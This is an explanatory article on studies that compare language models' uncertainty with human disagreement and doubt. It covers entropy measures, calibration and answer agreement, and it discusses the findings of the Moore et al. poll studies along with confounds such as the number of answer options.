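# Language models that share human doubt but not human answers

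## How doubt and answers are measured, and why they can come apart

A large language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After a multiple-choice question, those probabilities show which answer the model favours and how strongly. Psychologists and pollsters have long recorded the same two things about people, but comparisons between models and people are recent. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) described their study, *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, as the first direct comparison of human and model uncertainty on the same questions. Experiments since then have found that models tend to be most unsure on the questions that divide people most, yet often prefer a different answer from people.

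In an invented example, a survey question has three options, and 60 percent of respondents choose A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C. A model gives A a probability of 10 percent, B 60 percent and C 30 percent. By entropy, the usual measure of spread, the respondents and the model are equally unsure. Both have an entropy of 0.898 nats, which is 82 percent of the maximum for three options. But the model favours B, while most respondents chose A. Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which option holds which share, so all six ways of assigning 60, 30 and 10 percent to the options give the same entropy, though only two of them put 60 percent on A.

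### Entropy

An item is one question in a test or survey, together with its answer options. Its response distribution is the share of people, or of a model's probability, that falls on each option. If the shares are p₁ to pₖ for an item with k options, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Entropy, H, is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero when everything falls on one option and reaches its maximum, ln k, when all k options have equal shares. This maximum rises from 0.69 for two options to 1.39 for four, so an item can look more divisive just because it has more options. Normalised entropy, H / ln k, corrects for this and runs from 0 to 1. In the example, it is 0.898 / 1.099, or 0.82.

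A single number cannot fully describe a distribution of answers. An even split between two of three options (50/50/0) has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a distribution with a strong favourite (77/11.5/11.5) has nearly the same entropy, 0.70. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) also uses a simpler measure, dissensus, which is one minus the share of the most popular answer. Dissensus is 0.50 for the first distribution and 0.23 for the second, but it doesn't measure how the remaining responses are split among the other options.

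The human figure is also an estimate. With five respondents and three options, entropy can take only five values, and this noise weakens its correlation with anything else. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which measures people's choices about invented words, checks whether different people produce the same pattern. It splits the participants into random halves 1,000 times and correlates the two halves' answers across items.

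### Reading doubt from a model

Models rarely put all their next-token probability on the option letters. Suppose that after the word "Answer:" a model puts 0.08 on A, 0.48 on B, 0.24 on C and the remaining 0.20 on "The", the start of a full sentence. Choice entropy keeps only the option letters and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which gives the 10/60/30 split of the example and an entropy of 0.898 nats. Entropy over the whole vocabulary also counts "The" and is 1.22 nats. If the 0.20 were instead spread evenly over twenty different openings, the whole-vocabulary entropy would rise to 1.82 nats, even though the model's relative preferences among A, B and C would be unchanged.

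Top-k entropy lies between these. It keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever they are, and rescales their probabilities. In *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) used values of k from 5 to 100. They also tried top-p measures, which keep the most probable tokens up to a fixed share p of the total probability. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) argue for narrower measures because grammar and format also restrict which tokens are likely, so low entropy may reflect those restrictions rather than a settled answer. They also looked for doubt that the output does not show, using probes, which are simple statistical models that read a quantity off a network's internal activations. They studied both base models, which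 have learned only to predict text, and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which are trained further to follow instructions.

Models often favour a particular letter or position, so the order of the options matters too. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) presented each four-option item four times, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position, and averaged the probabilities. This is sensible, but it changes what the entropy means. A model that picked the letter A with full certainty every time would have zero entropy on each run but maximum entropy after averaging, because A would label a different option each time.

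Säuberli and colleagues also found that most models, especially very large ones, put almost all their probability on one option, far more than people's answers warrant. They corrected for this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns 90/8/2 into roughly 69/21/10 and raises the entropy from 0.375 to 0.815 nats, but keeps the options in the same order. Researchers can therefore bring a model's doubt closer to people's without changing its answers. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, did this with RoBERTa, an earlier language model, on sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people. The average gap between the model's entropy and people's fell from 0.30 to 0.21, and accuracy stayed at 0.74.

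### A divided group and an unsure person

On the human side the main difficulty is that a response distribution describes a crowd. Take a group that splits evenly over the death penalty. Perhaps every member is torn. Or perhaps half are 99 percent sure that it is right and half 99 percent sure that it is wrong. The response distribution is 50/50 in both cases, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the individuals differ greatly. The arithmetic separates the two parts:

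entropy of the group = average entropy within each person + divergence between persons

In the torn group, all 0.693 nats come from doubt within each person. In the group of opposed believers, only 0.056 nats do, and the other 0.637 come from disagreement between the camps. One would expect this second pattern on moral questions. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) describes people with a moral conviction as experiencing it much like a fact about the world, and as more confident than others that their position is correct.

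In less charged material the gap is smaller but still visible. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people per item whether a sentence followed from a caption, contradicted it or did neither, and to rate their own confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 on items where all five agreed and 4.67 on items that split three to two. Confidence fell with disagreement, but people were still fairly sure of themselves on the split items. These measurements are rough because each item had only five judgements, and the items all came from one originally neutral category. *In the Eye of the Beholder* calls the two signals "related but complementary", which seems right. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) also separates out reliability, because an annotator may feel certain and still label inconsistently.

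The psychologist Asher Koriat offers one explanation of why disagreement between people and personal doubt should be related. A person choosing between two options draws a few considerations from a pool shared by people of similar background, picks the option that most of them favour, and feels more confident the more they agree. Suppose 70 percent of the pool favours A and everyone draws seven considerations. Then 87 percent of people will choose A, and about a third will have drawn a close four-to-three mix. If the pool is balanced, choices split evenly and more than half of the draws are that close. A more balanced pool therefore produces both more disagreement and more doubt. But Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, found that the link depends on the item. They reanalysed people's predictions of whether they would later remember word pairs.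 For closely associated pairs, the strength of one person's prediction correlated at 0.48 with the share of others who made the same prediction. For unrelated pairs, the correlation was only 0.04.

The usual measure of individual doubt is response time, on the assumption that people take longer when they are unsure. Moore and colleagues' 2026 comparison used it for 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered, alongside the entropy of the group's answers. The measure is convenient but impure. A standard model of decision times, which *Task Switching* sets out, separates three components:

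- non-decision time, for taking in the question and making the response;
- the rate at which evidence accumulates;
- caution, meaning how much evidence a person requires before answering.

Only the rate of evidence is close to what people mean by doubt. Caution varies considerably between people. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* reports that its slower participants were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57 between a participant's average response time and accuracy. The relation between response time and confidence also varies with the task. *Left or right?* reports that faster answers went with higher confidence in both of its experiments, but much more strongly when people chose which opening to pass through than when they judged which was wider.

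Averaging response times over the same people for every item removes some of the variation that doesn't come from doubt, because a cautious person is slow on every item. It doesn't correct for reading time, since a long question takes longer to answer even when nobody is in doubt.

### Difficulty is something else again

On items with a right answer, researchers also measure difficulty. The simplest figure is the share of people who answer correctly, but that share depends on who took the test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, tries to separate the person from the item. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a person has an ability θ, an item has a difficulty b, and

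P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is one half. A student with ability θ = 1 has a chance of 1 / (1 + e), about 0.27, on an item with difficulty b = 2, and a student with θ = 3 has a chance of 0.73. The item would look hard in a class of students like the first and easy in a class like the second, although b is 2 in both. Säuberli and colleagues used a fuller version with a guessing floor. With a floor of 0.25, as for blind guessing among four options, the first student's chance rises to 0.45. Using the same value of b for people and models assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the item tests the same ability in both.

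Difficulty is easy to confuse with doubt because the two often rise together. They diverge on items with a tempting distractor (a wrong option in a multiple-choice item). Suppose 90 percent of people choose the same distractor, 4 percent choose the right answer, and the other two options get 3 percent each. Measured by share correct, the item is extremely hard, but its normalised entropy is only 0.31. The entropy would be the same if 90 percent had chosen the right answer and 4 percent the distractor. An item on which people guess at random among four options has the maximum entropy, yet 25 percent get it right.

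People do not feel unsure when a question misleads them. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* summarises results from about 20 tasks that included questions most people get wrong. On those questions, people were more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Confidence rose with an answer's popularity, and it tracked accuracy only because popular answers are usually correct.

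The relation is also imperfect for models. Mickus and colleagues tested many indicators of how hard an item is for a set of models, using sentence pairs with many human labels. All the indicators correlated positively with human disagreement, but fairly weakly. Indicators that used the reference answer, such as how many models failed the item, nearly always did better than indicators of doubt alone, so entropy is not interchangeable with difficulty.

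### Comparing two sets of answers

Answer agreement is the share of items on which the model's top option is also the one most people chose. It is easy to interpret but rather crude, since it treats a narrow favourite the same as an overwhelming one. The Kendall distance is finer because it compares whole preference orders, counting the pairs of options that the two orders rank in opposite ways. Dividing that count by the total number of pairs gives a normalised distance from 0 for identical orders to 1 for reversed ones, and unrelated orders average 0.5. In the opening example, people rank A, B, C and the model ranks B, C, A. They disagree on two of the three pairs, A against B and A against C, so the normalised distance is two thirds.

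The central measure for doubt is uncertainty alignment, the correlation between human and model entropy across items. It is high when the two rise and fall together. Some researchers use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the relation fits a straight line, and others use Spearman's, which compares only the rank order. Neither requires the entropies to be equal, so a model with half the human entropy on every item would still score a perfect 1. The calculation also doesn't include the answers themselves, as three invented items show.

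| Item | People, A/B/C (%) | Model, A/B/C (%) | Entropy of each (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90/7/3 | 3/90/7 | 0.386 |
| 2 | 60/30/10 | 10/60/30 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 40/35/25 | 25/40/35 | 1.081 |

The correlation between a model's entropies and people's can be 1 even when their answers never agree. Models can also match people's answers while matching their doubt only weakly. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), four general-purpose models labelled the emotions in short texts without task-specific training, and their entropies correlated with people's at only 0.20 to 0.24. A smaller model trained on the task reached 0.47.

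Calibration concerns a different relation, between confidence and being right. If a model gives 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.9 and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.2. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes this gap in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

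Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. A model can have low calibration error without uncertainty alignment, and on divisive items the two can conflict. Baan and colleagues imagined a classifier that reproduces the human response distribution perfectly. It is always right when scored against the majority answer, but its confidence is only 0.6 on an item where people's answers split 60/30/10, so it counts as badly underconfident. On their data, this classifier had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14.

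### How far the two can separate

In item 1 of the table, nine in ten people choose A, and the model favors B just as strongly. At least one side is firmly wrong if the question has a right answer, but neither need be if it asks for an opinion. These are the only two possibilities, which limits how far the model's answers can differ from people's when its doubt matches theirs.

Let h be the share of items on which the most common human answer is right, and m the share on which the model's top answer is right. The two top answers must match on at least h + m − 1 of the items, however the errors are distributed. If both shares are 0.95, they match on at least 0.90 of the items. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, the minimum is only 0.10. When people and the model both usually know the answer, low doubt therefore goes with choosing the same option. They can show the same doubt but give different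 top answers only on opinion items or on items that at least one of them gets wrong.

High agreement on a factual test is for the same reason weak evidence of likeness. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, gives the calculation for two observers who answer independently. If each is right 95 percent of the time, both are right or both are wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of items. At an accuracy of 71.9 percent the figure is still 60 percent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called error consistency,

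κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means being right or wrong together. Two observers at 95 percent who coincide on 95 percent of items have a κ of about 0.47, and independent errors give zero. The correction has limits of its own. As *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out, κ is undefined when neither party makes a mistake, and it cannot be high when their accuracies differ widely. For accuracies of 95 and 60 percent the ceiling is about 0.15, even if every item the better party misses is one the weaker party misses too.

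Opinion questions avoid this problem. Moore, Watson and colleagues chose 38 survey questions without a correct answer because differences in knowledge between people and models could otherwise have distorted the comparison. Similar doubt on such questions does not determine which answer is chosen, and a finding of similar doubt with different answers needs an explanation. There are three competing explanations. First, the match may result from measurement, if the number of options or the method of reading the probabilities moves both entropies together. Second, it may come from the questions, because features such as vague wording or closely matched options make a question hard for both people and models, whatever their internal processes. Third, people and models may represent questions in similar ways, so that similar considerations conflict in both even when they end up favouring different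 options.

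## What the experiments found: similar doubt, different answers

Most of the evidence for similar doubt with different answers comes from three studies by Kyle Moore, Jesse Roberts, Daryl Watson and their co-authors that appeared between March 2025 and May 2026. All three used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because token probabilities are not available for most commercial models. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with sentences, photographs, emotions and online comments, and mostly found weaker correlations.

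### Opinion questions from Pew

For the March 2025 study, Moore and colleagues took their 38 questions from the American Trends Panel, a regular survey of US adults by the Pew Research Center. They left out questions on which opinion can shift quickly, such as approval ratings, and questions about personal experience, which a model doesn't have. Between 5,079 and 30,861 people had answered each question, so the human entropies are very precise. The responses ranged from nearly unanimous to almost evenly split. The researchers prompted base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral for the answer "with which you most agree".

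The team tried eight measures of model doubt:

- three entropies, taken over the whole vocabulary, over the option letters, and over the ten most probable tokens;
- nucleus size, the number of tokens that together hold about 95 percent of the probability;
- self-report, for which the researchers showed the model its own answer and read off how strongly it rated that answer "best" or "worst";
- response frequency, the probability of each option;
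- population variance, the amount by which an option's probability varies among 30 copies of the model, each with random parts of the network switched off;
- population self-report, the same self-rating collected from the 30 copies.

Moore and colleagues treated a correlation of 0.3 or more as significant. They write that only top-10 entropy, response frequency and population variance reached that threshold in most models, though they inconsistently add that nucleus size and choice entropy did too. Top-10 entropy is the most relevant of these results. Response frequency and population variance give a number for each option. For population variance, the team compared that number with the share of people who chose the option, so a high correlation partly reflects agreement about answers.

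A threshold of 0.3 is also low for 38 questions. With that many, a correlation must reach about 0.32 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and an observed value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from 0.21 to 0.71. Meeting the threshold in several models adds less evidence than it seems to, because all the models answered the same 38 questions.

Top-10 entropy tracked human uncertainty better in smaller models than in larger ones, while response frequency and population variance tracked it better in larger models. Moore and colleagues also used a linear regression to combine the five measures that give one number per question. Its predictions correlated with human entropy at more than 0.6 when they fitted and tested it on all 38 questions, and at about 0.5 on questions held out of the fitting. The held-out figure is more trustworthy because a regression on five predictors unrelated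 to human entropy would still reach a correlation of roughly 0.37 when fitted and tested on the same 38 questions.

### Nearly 3,000 poll questions

The Pew study did not cover how often models and people chose the same answer. In August 2025 Moore and colleagues measured both doubt and answers on 2,998 US poll questions from the Roper Center's archive, asked between 2017 and 2023. The questions had 3.77 options on average. They tested ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: five Llama and Mistral base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. They shuffled each question's options once and showed every model the same order.

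They also deleted options such as "don't know/refused" and rescaled the remaining shares to total 100 percent. They wanted to study choices, not refusals, but deleting these options removes the most direct sign of doubt that a poll records. If 40 percent of respondents answer yes, 40 percent no and 20 percent don't know, the human distribution becomes 50/50, the same as if everyone had a firm view and split evenly.

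Model doubt tracked human doubt much more closely than in the Pew study. Nine entropy measures correlated with human entropy at 0.5 or more in every one of the ten models. They were choice entropy, whole-vocabulary entropy, top-k entropy at all five values of k, and top-p entropy at the two highest values of p. The probability of the single most likely token did not consistently reach even 0.3. With almost 3,000 questions, chance is not a plausible explanation for correlations this large, although a correlation of 0.5 still accounts for only a quarter of the variation in human entropy. Moore and colleagues did not normalise the human entropies, so longer lists of options could have raised human and model entropy together.

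The answers matched far less well. Answer agreement was as follows.

| Model | Base (%) | Instruction-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 37.2 |
| Mistral 0.1 7B | 34.6 | 36.0 |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2 | 42.7 |

Instruction tuning raised answer agreement in all five pairs, and larger models generally did better. Even so, the best model's answer differed from the most common human answer on 57 percent of the questions.

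The order in which models ranked the remaining options predicted people's preferences even less well. The normalised Kendall distance averaged 0.476, close to the 0.5 expected from unrelated orders. Moore and colleagues call this effectively random, which is nearly right, but a few models did rank options very slightly as people do. The best model's mean distance was 0.441, which is too far below 0.5 to be luck across 2,998 questions.

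Moore and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of how well the models' answers match people's. They write that models and people "frequently agree" in the caption of their first figure, call the agreement "moderate" in the results section, and write that the two "rarely agree" in the conclusion. The right description depends on what the models are compared with. A randomly chosen respondent would give the most common answer as often as that answer's share of responses, which is 60 percent of the time on a question that splits 60/30/10. The models match the most common answer much less often than a random respondent would. It is less clear than it seems whether they do better than blind guessing.

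### The chance level

Moore and colleagues put the chance level at 0.265 and report that every model except the base version of Llama 3.2 1B beat it significantly. Their figure equals one divided by the average number of options per question (1/3.77), which would be correct if every question had the same number of options. When the number varies, the chance level is the average of 1/k over the questions, where k is the number of options for each question. This is always higher than one divided by the average number of options.

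If one question has two options and another has six, a random guesser picks the most common answer half the time on the first and a sixth of the time on the second, an average of 0.333. Dividing one by the average number of options, which is four, gives only 0.25.

Moore and colleagues do not report how many questions had two options, three options and so on, but the spread of their Kendall distances offers a clue. For unrelated orders of k options, the variance of the normalised distance is

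(2k + 5) / (18k(k − 1))

This gives a standard deviation of 0.50 for two options, 0.32 for three, 0.25 for four and 0.20 for five. The models' standard deviations were all close to 0.343, well above the value for four options, so the questions probably did not cluster around four options, and many may have had only two. For example, a hypothetical mix of 41 percent two-option and 59 percent five-option questions would average 3.77 options and produce a standard deviation of 0.36. Guessing on that mix would succeed 32 percent of the time.

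Both versions of Llama 3.2 1B and the base version of Llama 3.2 3B do no better than guessing when the chance level is 32 percent. The best model's lead over chance shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 10. These are rough estimates because the real mix of questions may differ, but the direction of the error is certain.

Because the team shuffled the options, a model that always chose the letter A would score at chance on average, just like one that guessed at random. Low agreement in the smallest models may therefore reflect a habit with letters rather than an unusual set of opinions. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B chose answers at about the chance level, yet its entropies correlated with people's at 0.5 or more. If its choices barely depended on what the questions were about, shared considerations are unlikely to explain this match in doubt.

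Moore and colleagues also left for later work a simple check of whether agreement was lower on the questions that divided people most. Without that check, readers cannot tell how much the different answers matter. A model that picks the less popular side hardly departs from public opinion if people split 51/49, but departs substantially if they split 90/10.

### General knowledge, reading and free answers

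In May 2026 Moore and colleagues changed the models, the measures and the questions. They tested 15 base models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, and an instruction-tuned version of each. This time they normalised the entropies. They also added together the probabilities of variants such as "A", "a" and "A.", and placed two solved examples before every question. The human data came from three sets of questions:

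- the Coane set, named after the first author of the database: the 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered, each with four options;
- CamChoice: 504 Cambridge reading-comprehension questions, each with a passage and four options;
- ProtoQA: 8,724 questions in the style of the game show Family Feud, with about five options and 89 respondents per question.

Alignment was clearest on the Coane set. Every question in it has four options, so differences in the number of options cannot explain the result. But the correlations were only weak to moderate. For Gemma 2 9B, the best output measure reached 0.32, about half the correlation that a probe obtained from the model's internal activations. On the reading questions, only some combinations of model and measure showed significant correlations.

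On ProtoQA the correlations were consistently significant but very weak. Significance means little there, since with 8,724 questions even a correlation of 0.03 passes the usual 5 percent test. The correlations were far weaker than the 0.5 on the Roper questions, although both sets are supposed to measure opinion. Normalisation may explain part of the difference, and the nature of the questions probably matters too. One ProtoQA item asks for something at the beach that might protect you from the sun, and its options include umbrella, sunscreen and sun hat. Respondents had supplied these answers themselves, whereas the models chose from a finished list. High human entropy on such an item means that different people thought of different things, possibly without any of them feeling doubt.

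The team also asked the models the Coane questions without answer options and measured doubt over the words they generated. They averaged the measures over the full output and over only the part before the closing brace that marked the end of the answer, and also looked at the first token alone. Only Falcon 3 10B's doubt correlated with human doubt, and that correlation disappeared when the team ignored everything after the brace.

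The match between human and model doubt may not depend on having options to choose from. The free-answer experiment changed the format and the human measure together, and either change could have removed the correlation. The team had no response distribution for the free answers, so it used people's response times instead. These had correlated only sporadically with model doubt even when the options were present.

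Instruction-tuned models matched human doubt less closely than their base versions did on nearly every measure. On the Roper questions, instruction tuning had raised agreement with human answers in every pair of base and tuned models. Together, these results suggest that training can bring a model's answers closer to people's while moving its doubt further away, though nobody has yet shown both effects on the same questions.

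Model size had no consistent effect on uncertainty alignment, but larger models were more accurate, with correlations between parameter count and accuracy of 0.45 to 0.71 on the factual sets. Moore and colleagues give no figures for how answer agreement changed with size, but they report that it rose on the knowledge questions, though less steeply than accuracy, and hardly at all on ProtoQA. On factual questions, the models were generally right more often than they matched the most common human answer, so some of their answers must have been right when the most common human answer was wrong.

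### Matching answers with mismatched doubt

In other tasks the pattern often reverses, and models choose the same answers as people without sharing their doubt. Riedler and colleagues found this reversal in a single entailment experiment, published in November 2026. They paired each of 225 sentences with a caption in one version and with the photograph the caption described in the other. The same five people judged both versions. The researchers then gave the items to 13 vision-language models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, which accept images as well as text.

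With captions, the models chose the majority answer on 70 to 91 percent of the items, but the median correlation between their entropy and human uncertainty (measured by disagreement or by low confidence) was only 0.235. With photographs, agreement fell to between 45 and 62 percent and the median correlation to 0.147, and only about half of the individual correlations were statistically significant. When most people judged that the photograph contradicted the sentence, the models agreed on only 4 to 42 percent of the items.

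Both halves of the caption result are weaker than they look. Most caption items had a majority for "neither", so a model could score well by giving that answer almost every time. All five people agreed on 105 of the 225 items, so human entropy is zero on those items, which leaves little variation for a correlation to measure. Unlike the Roper study, the experiment did check whether the models' match with the majority depended on how much people agreed. The models matched the majority most often where people were unanimous or nearly so, and less often where people split. Some of the different answers in other studies may also be on questions where people had no clear favourite.

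Image classifiers can share people's doubt about a photograph of a face and still choose a different label. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight classifiers on FER+, a set of face photographs, each labelled with an emotion by up to ten people. The classifiers are not language models, but they give a probability for every label, so the same measures apply. The entropy of their predictions correlated with the entropy of people's labels at 0.42 to 0.55. On 1,376 of the 3,572 test images, both the people and the classifiers were divided. On 497 of those (36 percent), most classifiers chose a different label from the human majority. This was about a quarter as common, at 9 percent (103 of 1,195 images), where people were divided but the classifiers were unanimous.

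The same classifiers behaved quite differently on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles with about 50 human labels each. Correlations ran from 0.24 to 0.35. All eight classifiers agreed on the label for 5,044 photographs on which people disagreed, and that label was correct for all but eight of them. Singh and Pakrashi regard such cases as the main danger, because nothing in the models' output would flag the image for review. Their count probably overstates the problem, since one careless click among 50 people is enough to count as disagreement, and the average human entropy was only 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1.

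### Training on people's disagreements

In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) had already compared human and model doubt on the CIFAR-10H photographs and two other image sets. They expected a strong correlation and tried six ways of estimating the model's doubt. The best correlations were 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, 0.35 on photographs with added visual noise, and practically zero on CIFAR-N, another set of everyday objects. They concluded that there was no clear correlation.

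The two groups' results differ less than their summaries suggest, because a correlation of 0.35 would have counted as significant alignment by the threshold in the Moore studies. The near-zero correlation on CIFAR-N is harder to explain. CIFAR-N had few judgements per image, which makes its human entropies noisy, but the photographs with added noise had equally few and gave the highest correlation of the three. Perhaps the added noise made some images hard to recognise, so that the variation in people's labels reflected real difficulty.

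A network usually learns from a single label per image, such as "cat". Mendes and colleagues then trained theirs on the spread of human labels instead, such as "80 percent cat, 20 percent dog" for an unclear picture. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on the noisy photographs. On CIFAR-N it rose from 0.003 to 0.09 but remained insignificant.

Emotion labelling gave a similar result. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (April 2026) tested models on 2,000 Reddit comments, with 28 categories to choose from. Each model responded to each comment 40 times, at several temperatures, and the shares of its answers were used as its response distribution. The four untuned models, including the commercial Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, had entropy correlations about half as high as that of RoBERTa, a far smaller model trained on comments from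 the same collection. Some of this entropy isn't doubt, because the models could name several emotions at once and a comment may plainly express both joy and gratitude.

The untuned models also chose different emotions from people, and three of the four chose disapproval much too often. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, was 0.45 to 0.59 between the untuned models and people, and 0.30 between RoBERTa and people. On comments that all the annotators had labelled identically, it was still 0.31 to 0.56 for the untuned models, against 0.10 for RoBERTa, so the untuned models gave different answers even when people found the choice clear. Agreement depended heavily on the emotion, and was good for gratitude, which people usually express with an obvious word, but poor for realization, which a reader has to infer.

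The image and emotion results both indicate that a model can learn where people disagree if its training data contain human labels for the task. It learns this less well from general training on text.

### Commercial and larger models

Researchers who cannot see token probabilities can instead estimate a reasoning model's doubt from the length of the text it writes before it answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares this length with the spread of people's ratings of how likely a conclusion is. The correlation was 0.50 for Google's Gemini-3, the highest of any model tested. Length correlated much more weakly with people's response times, at 0.25 or less in every model. The models' ratings differed from people's, and although pooling the ratings of all the models reduced the gap, it was still larger than the gap between one group of people and another. The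 Gemini-3 result comes closest to reproducing the Roper pattern in a strong commercial model. Length is an ambiguous sign of doubt, though, because some problems take more words to work through whether or not the answer is in doubt.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this with three small commercial models in an experiment on educational assessment. All three gave lower confidence ratings when human raters had disagreed. Claude Haiku's average fell from 0.909 on unanimous decisions to 0.833 on split ones, and GPT Nano's fell from 0.824 to 0.769. Gemini Lite's fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, a consistent drop, but too small to be of much practical use.

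Disagreement between models can also serve as a measure of doubt, in place of a single model's uncertainty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 13 models that labelled texts from earlier social-science projects. In the projects with more reliable human coding, the models agreed with a human coder on about 89 percent of clear texts and 66 percent of ambiguous ones. They also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that people disagreed about. Some drop in agreement with a human coder is inevitable, because two humans also agree less often on such texts.

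An October 2026 experiment on content moderation shows most plainly how much the choice of measure matters. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) used 142,658 online comments, which human raters had judged toxic or not, to test a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav first measured the model's doubt by how close its probability of "toxic" came to 50 percent. This measure had almost no correlation with disagreement among the raters (−0.04). For example, the model was 96 percent sure that one comment was toxic, although only 30 percent of raters had flagged it.

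Yadav then averaged the entropies of the model's answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult. This second measure correlated with human disagreement at 0.60. The same model's uncertainty about the same comments can therefore appear to track human disagreement well or not at all, depending on the questions asked. The improvement did not carry over to a set of hate-speech comments from another platform, where the correlation was 0.15. An open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b, showed a weaker form of the same effect on 435 of the original comments.

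Yadav also tested 14 frontier models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3, but compared only their accuracy and calibration, and used just 56 comments. It remains largely untested whether such models are more uncertain where people disagree more, though there are indirect signs, such as the length of Gemini 3's reasoning.

The table brings the results together.

| Task | Study | Measure of model doubt | Correlation with human doubt | Answer agreement |
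|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew opinion questions | Moore and colleagues, March 2025 | Top-10 entropy | 0.3 or more in most models | Not reported |
| Roper poll questions | Moore and colleagues, August 2025 | Nine entropy measures | 0.5 or more in all ten models | 27–43% |
| General knowledge, four options | Moore and colleagues, May 2026 | Normalised entropy and related measures | Weak to moderate | Described in words only |
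| Cambridge reading questions | Moore and colleagues, May 2026 | As above | Sporadic | Described in words only |
| ProtoQA | Moore and colleagues, May 2026 | As above | Very weak | Described in words only |
| General knowledge, free answers | Moore and colleagues, May 2026 | Average over generated tokens | Almost none (response time) | Not reported |
| Entailment from captions | Riedler and colleagues | Normalised entropy | Median 0.235 | 70–91% |
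| Entailment from photographs | Riedler and colleagues | Normalised entropy | Median 0.147 | 45–62% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* | Entropy of 40 responses; output probabilities for RoBERTa | 0.20–0.24 untuned, 0.47 fine-tuned | Not reported |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10H) | Mendes and colleagues | Six estimates of doubt | 0.06–0.24; 0.34 after training on label spreads | Not reported |
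| Emotions in faces (FER+) | Singh and Pakrashi | Normalised entropy | 0.42–0.55 | 64% where both sides were divided |
| Likelihood ratings | *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* | Length of reasoning | Up to 0.50 | Ratings differ from people's |
| Toxic comments | Yadav | Closeness to 50%; entropy over six sub-questions | −0.04; 0.60 | Not reported |

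## First view: the match is produced by the way it is measured

Longer lists of options allow higher entropy, so human and model entropy can rise and fall together across questions with different numbers of options, even if the content of the questions has no effect on the model's answers. This is the main reason to distrust the correlations of 0.5 or more on the Roper poll questions.

### More options, more entropy

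A thought experiment shows how large the effect could be. For every question, a computer makes up two response distributions, one for people and one for a model, independently of each other. It treats every possible way of splitting 100 percent among the options as equally likely, which statisticians call a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. The average entropy for k options is then

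average H = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

which is 0.50 nats for two options and 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 for three.

| Options | Maximum entropy (nats) | Average entropy of random splits (nats) | Average normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.45 | 0.81 |

If these five option counts are equally common, the two sets of entropies correlate at about 0.76, although they share only the number of options. The correlation equals the share of the variance in entropy that comes from option counts. Differences between option counts add 0.113 to the variance and differences among questions with the same count add 0.035, so the share is 0.113 / (0.113 + 0.035), or 0.76. With normalised entropy, average entropy differs much less between option counts and the correlation falls to about 0.03.

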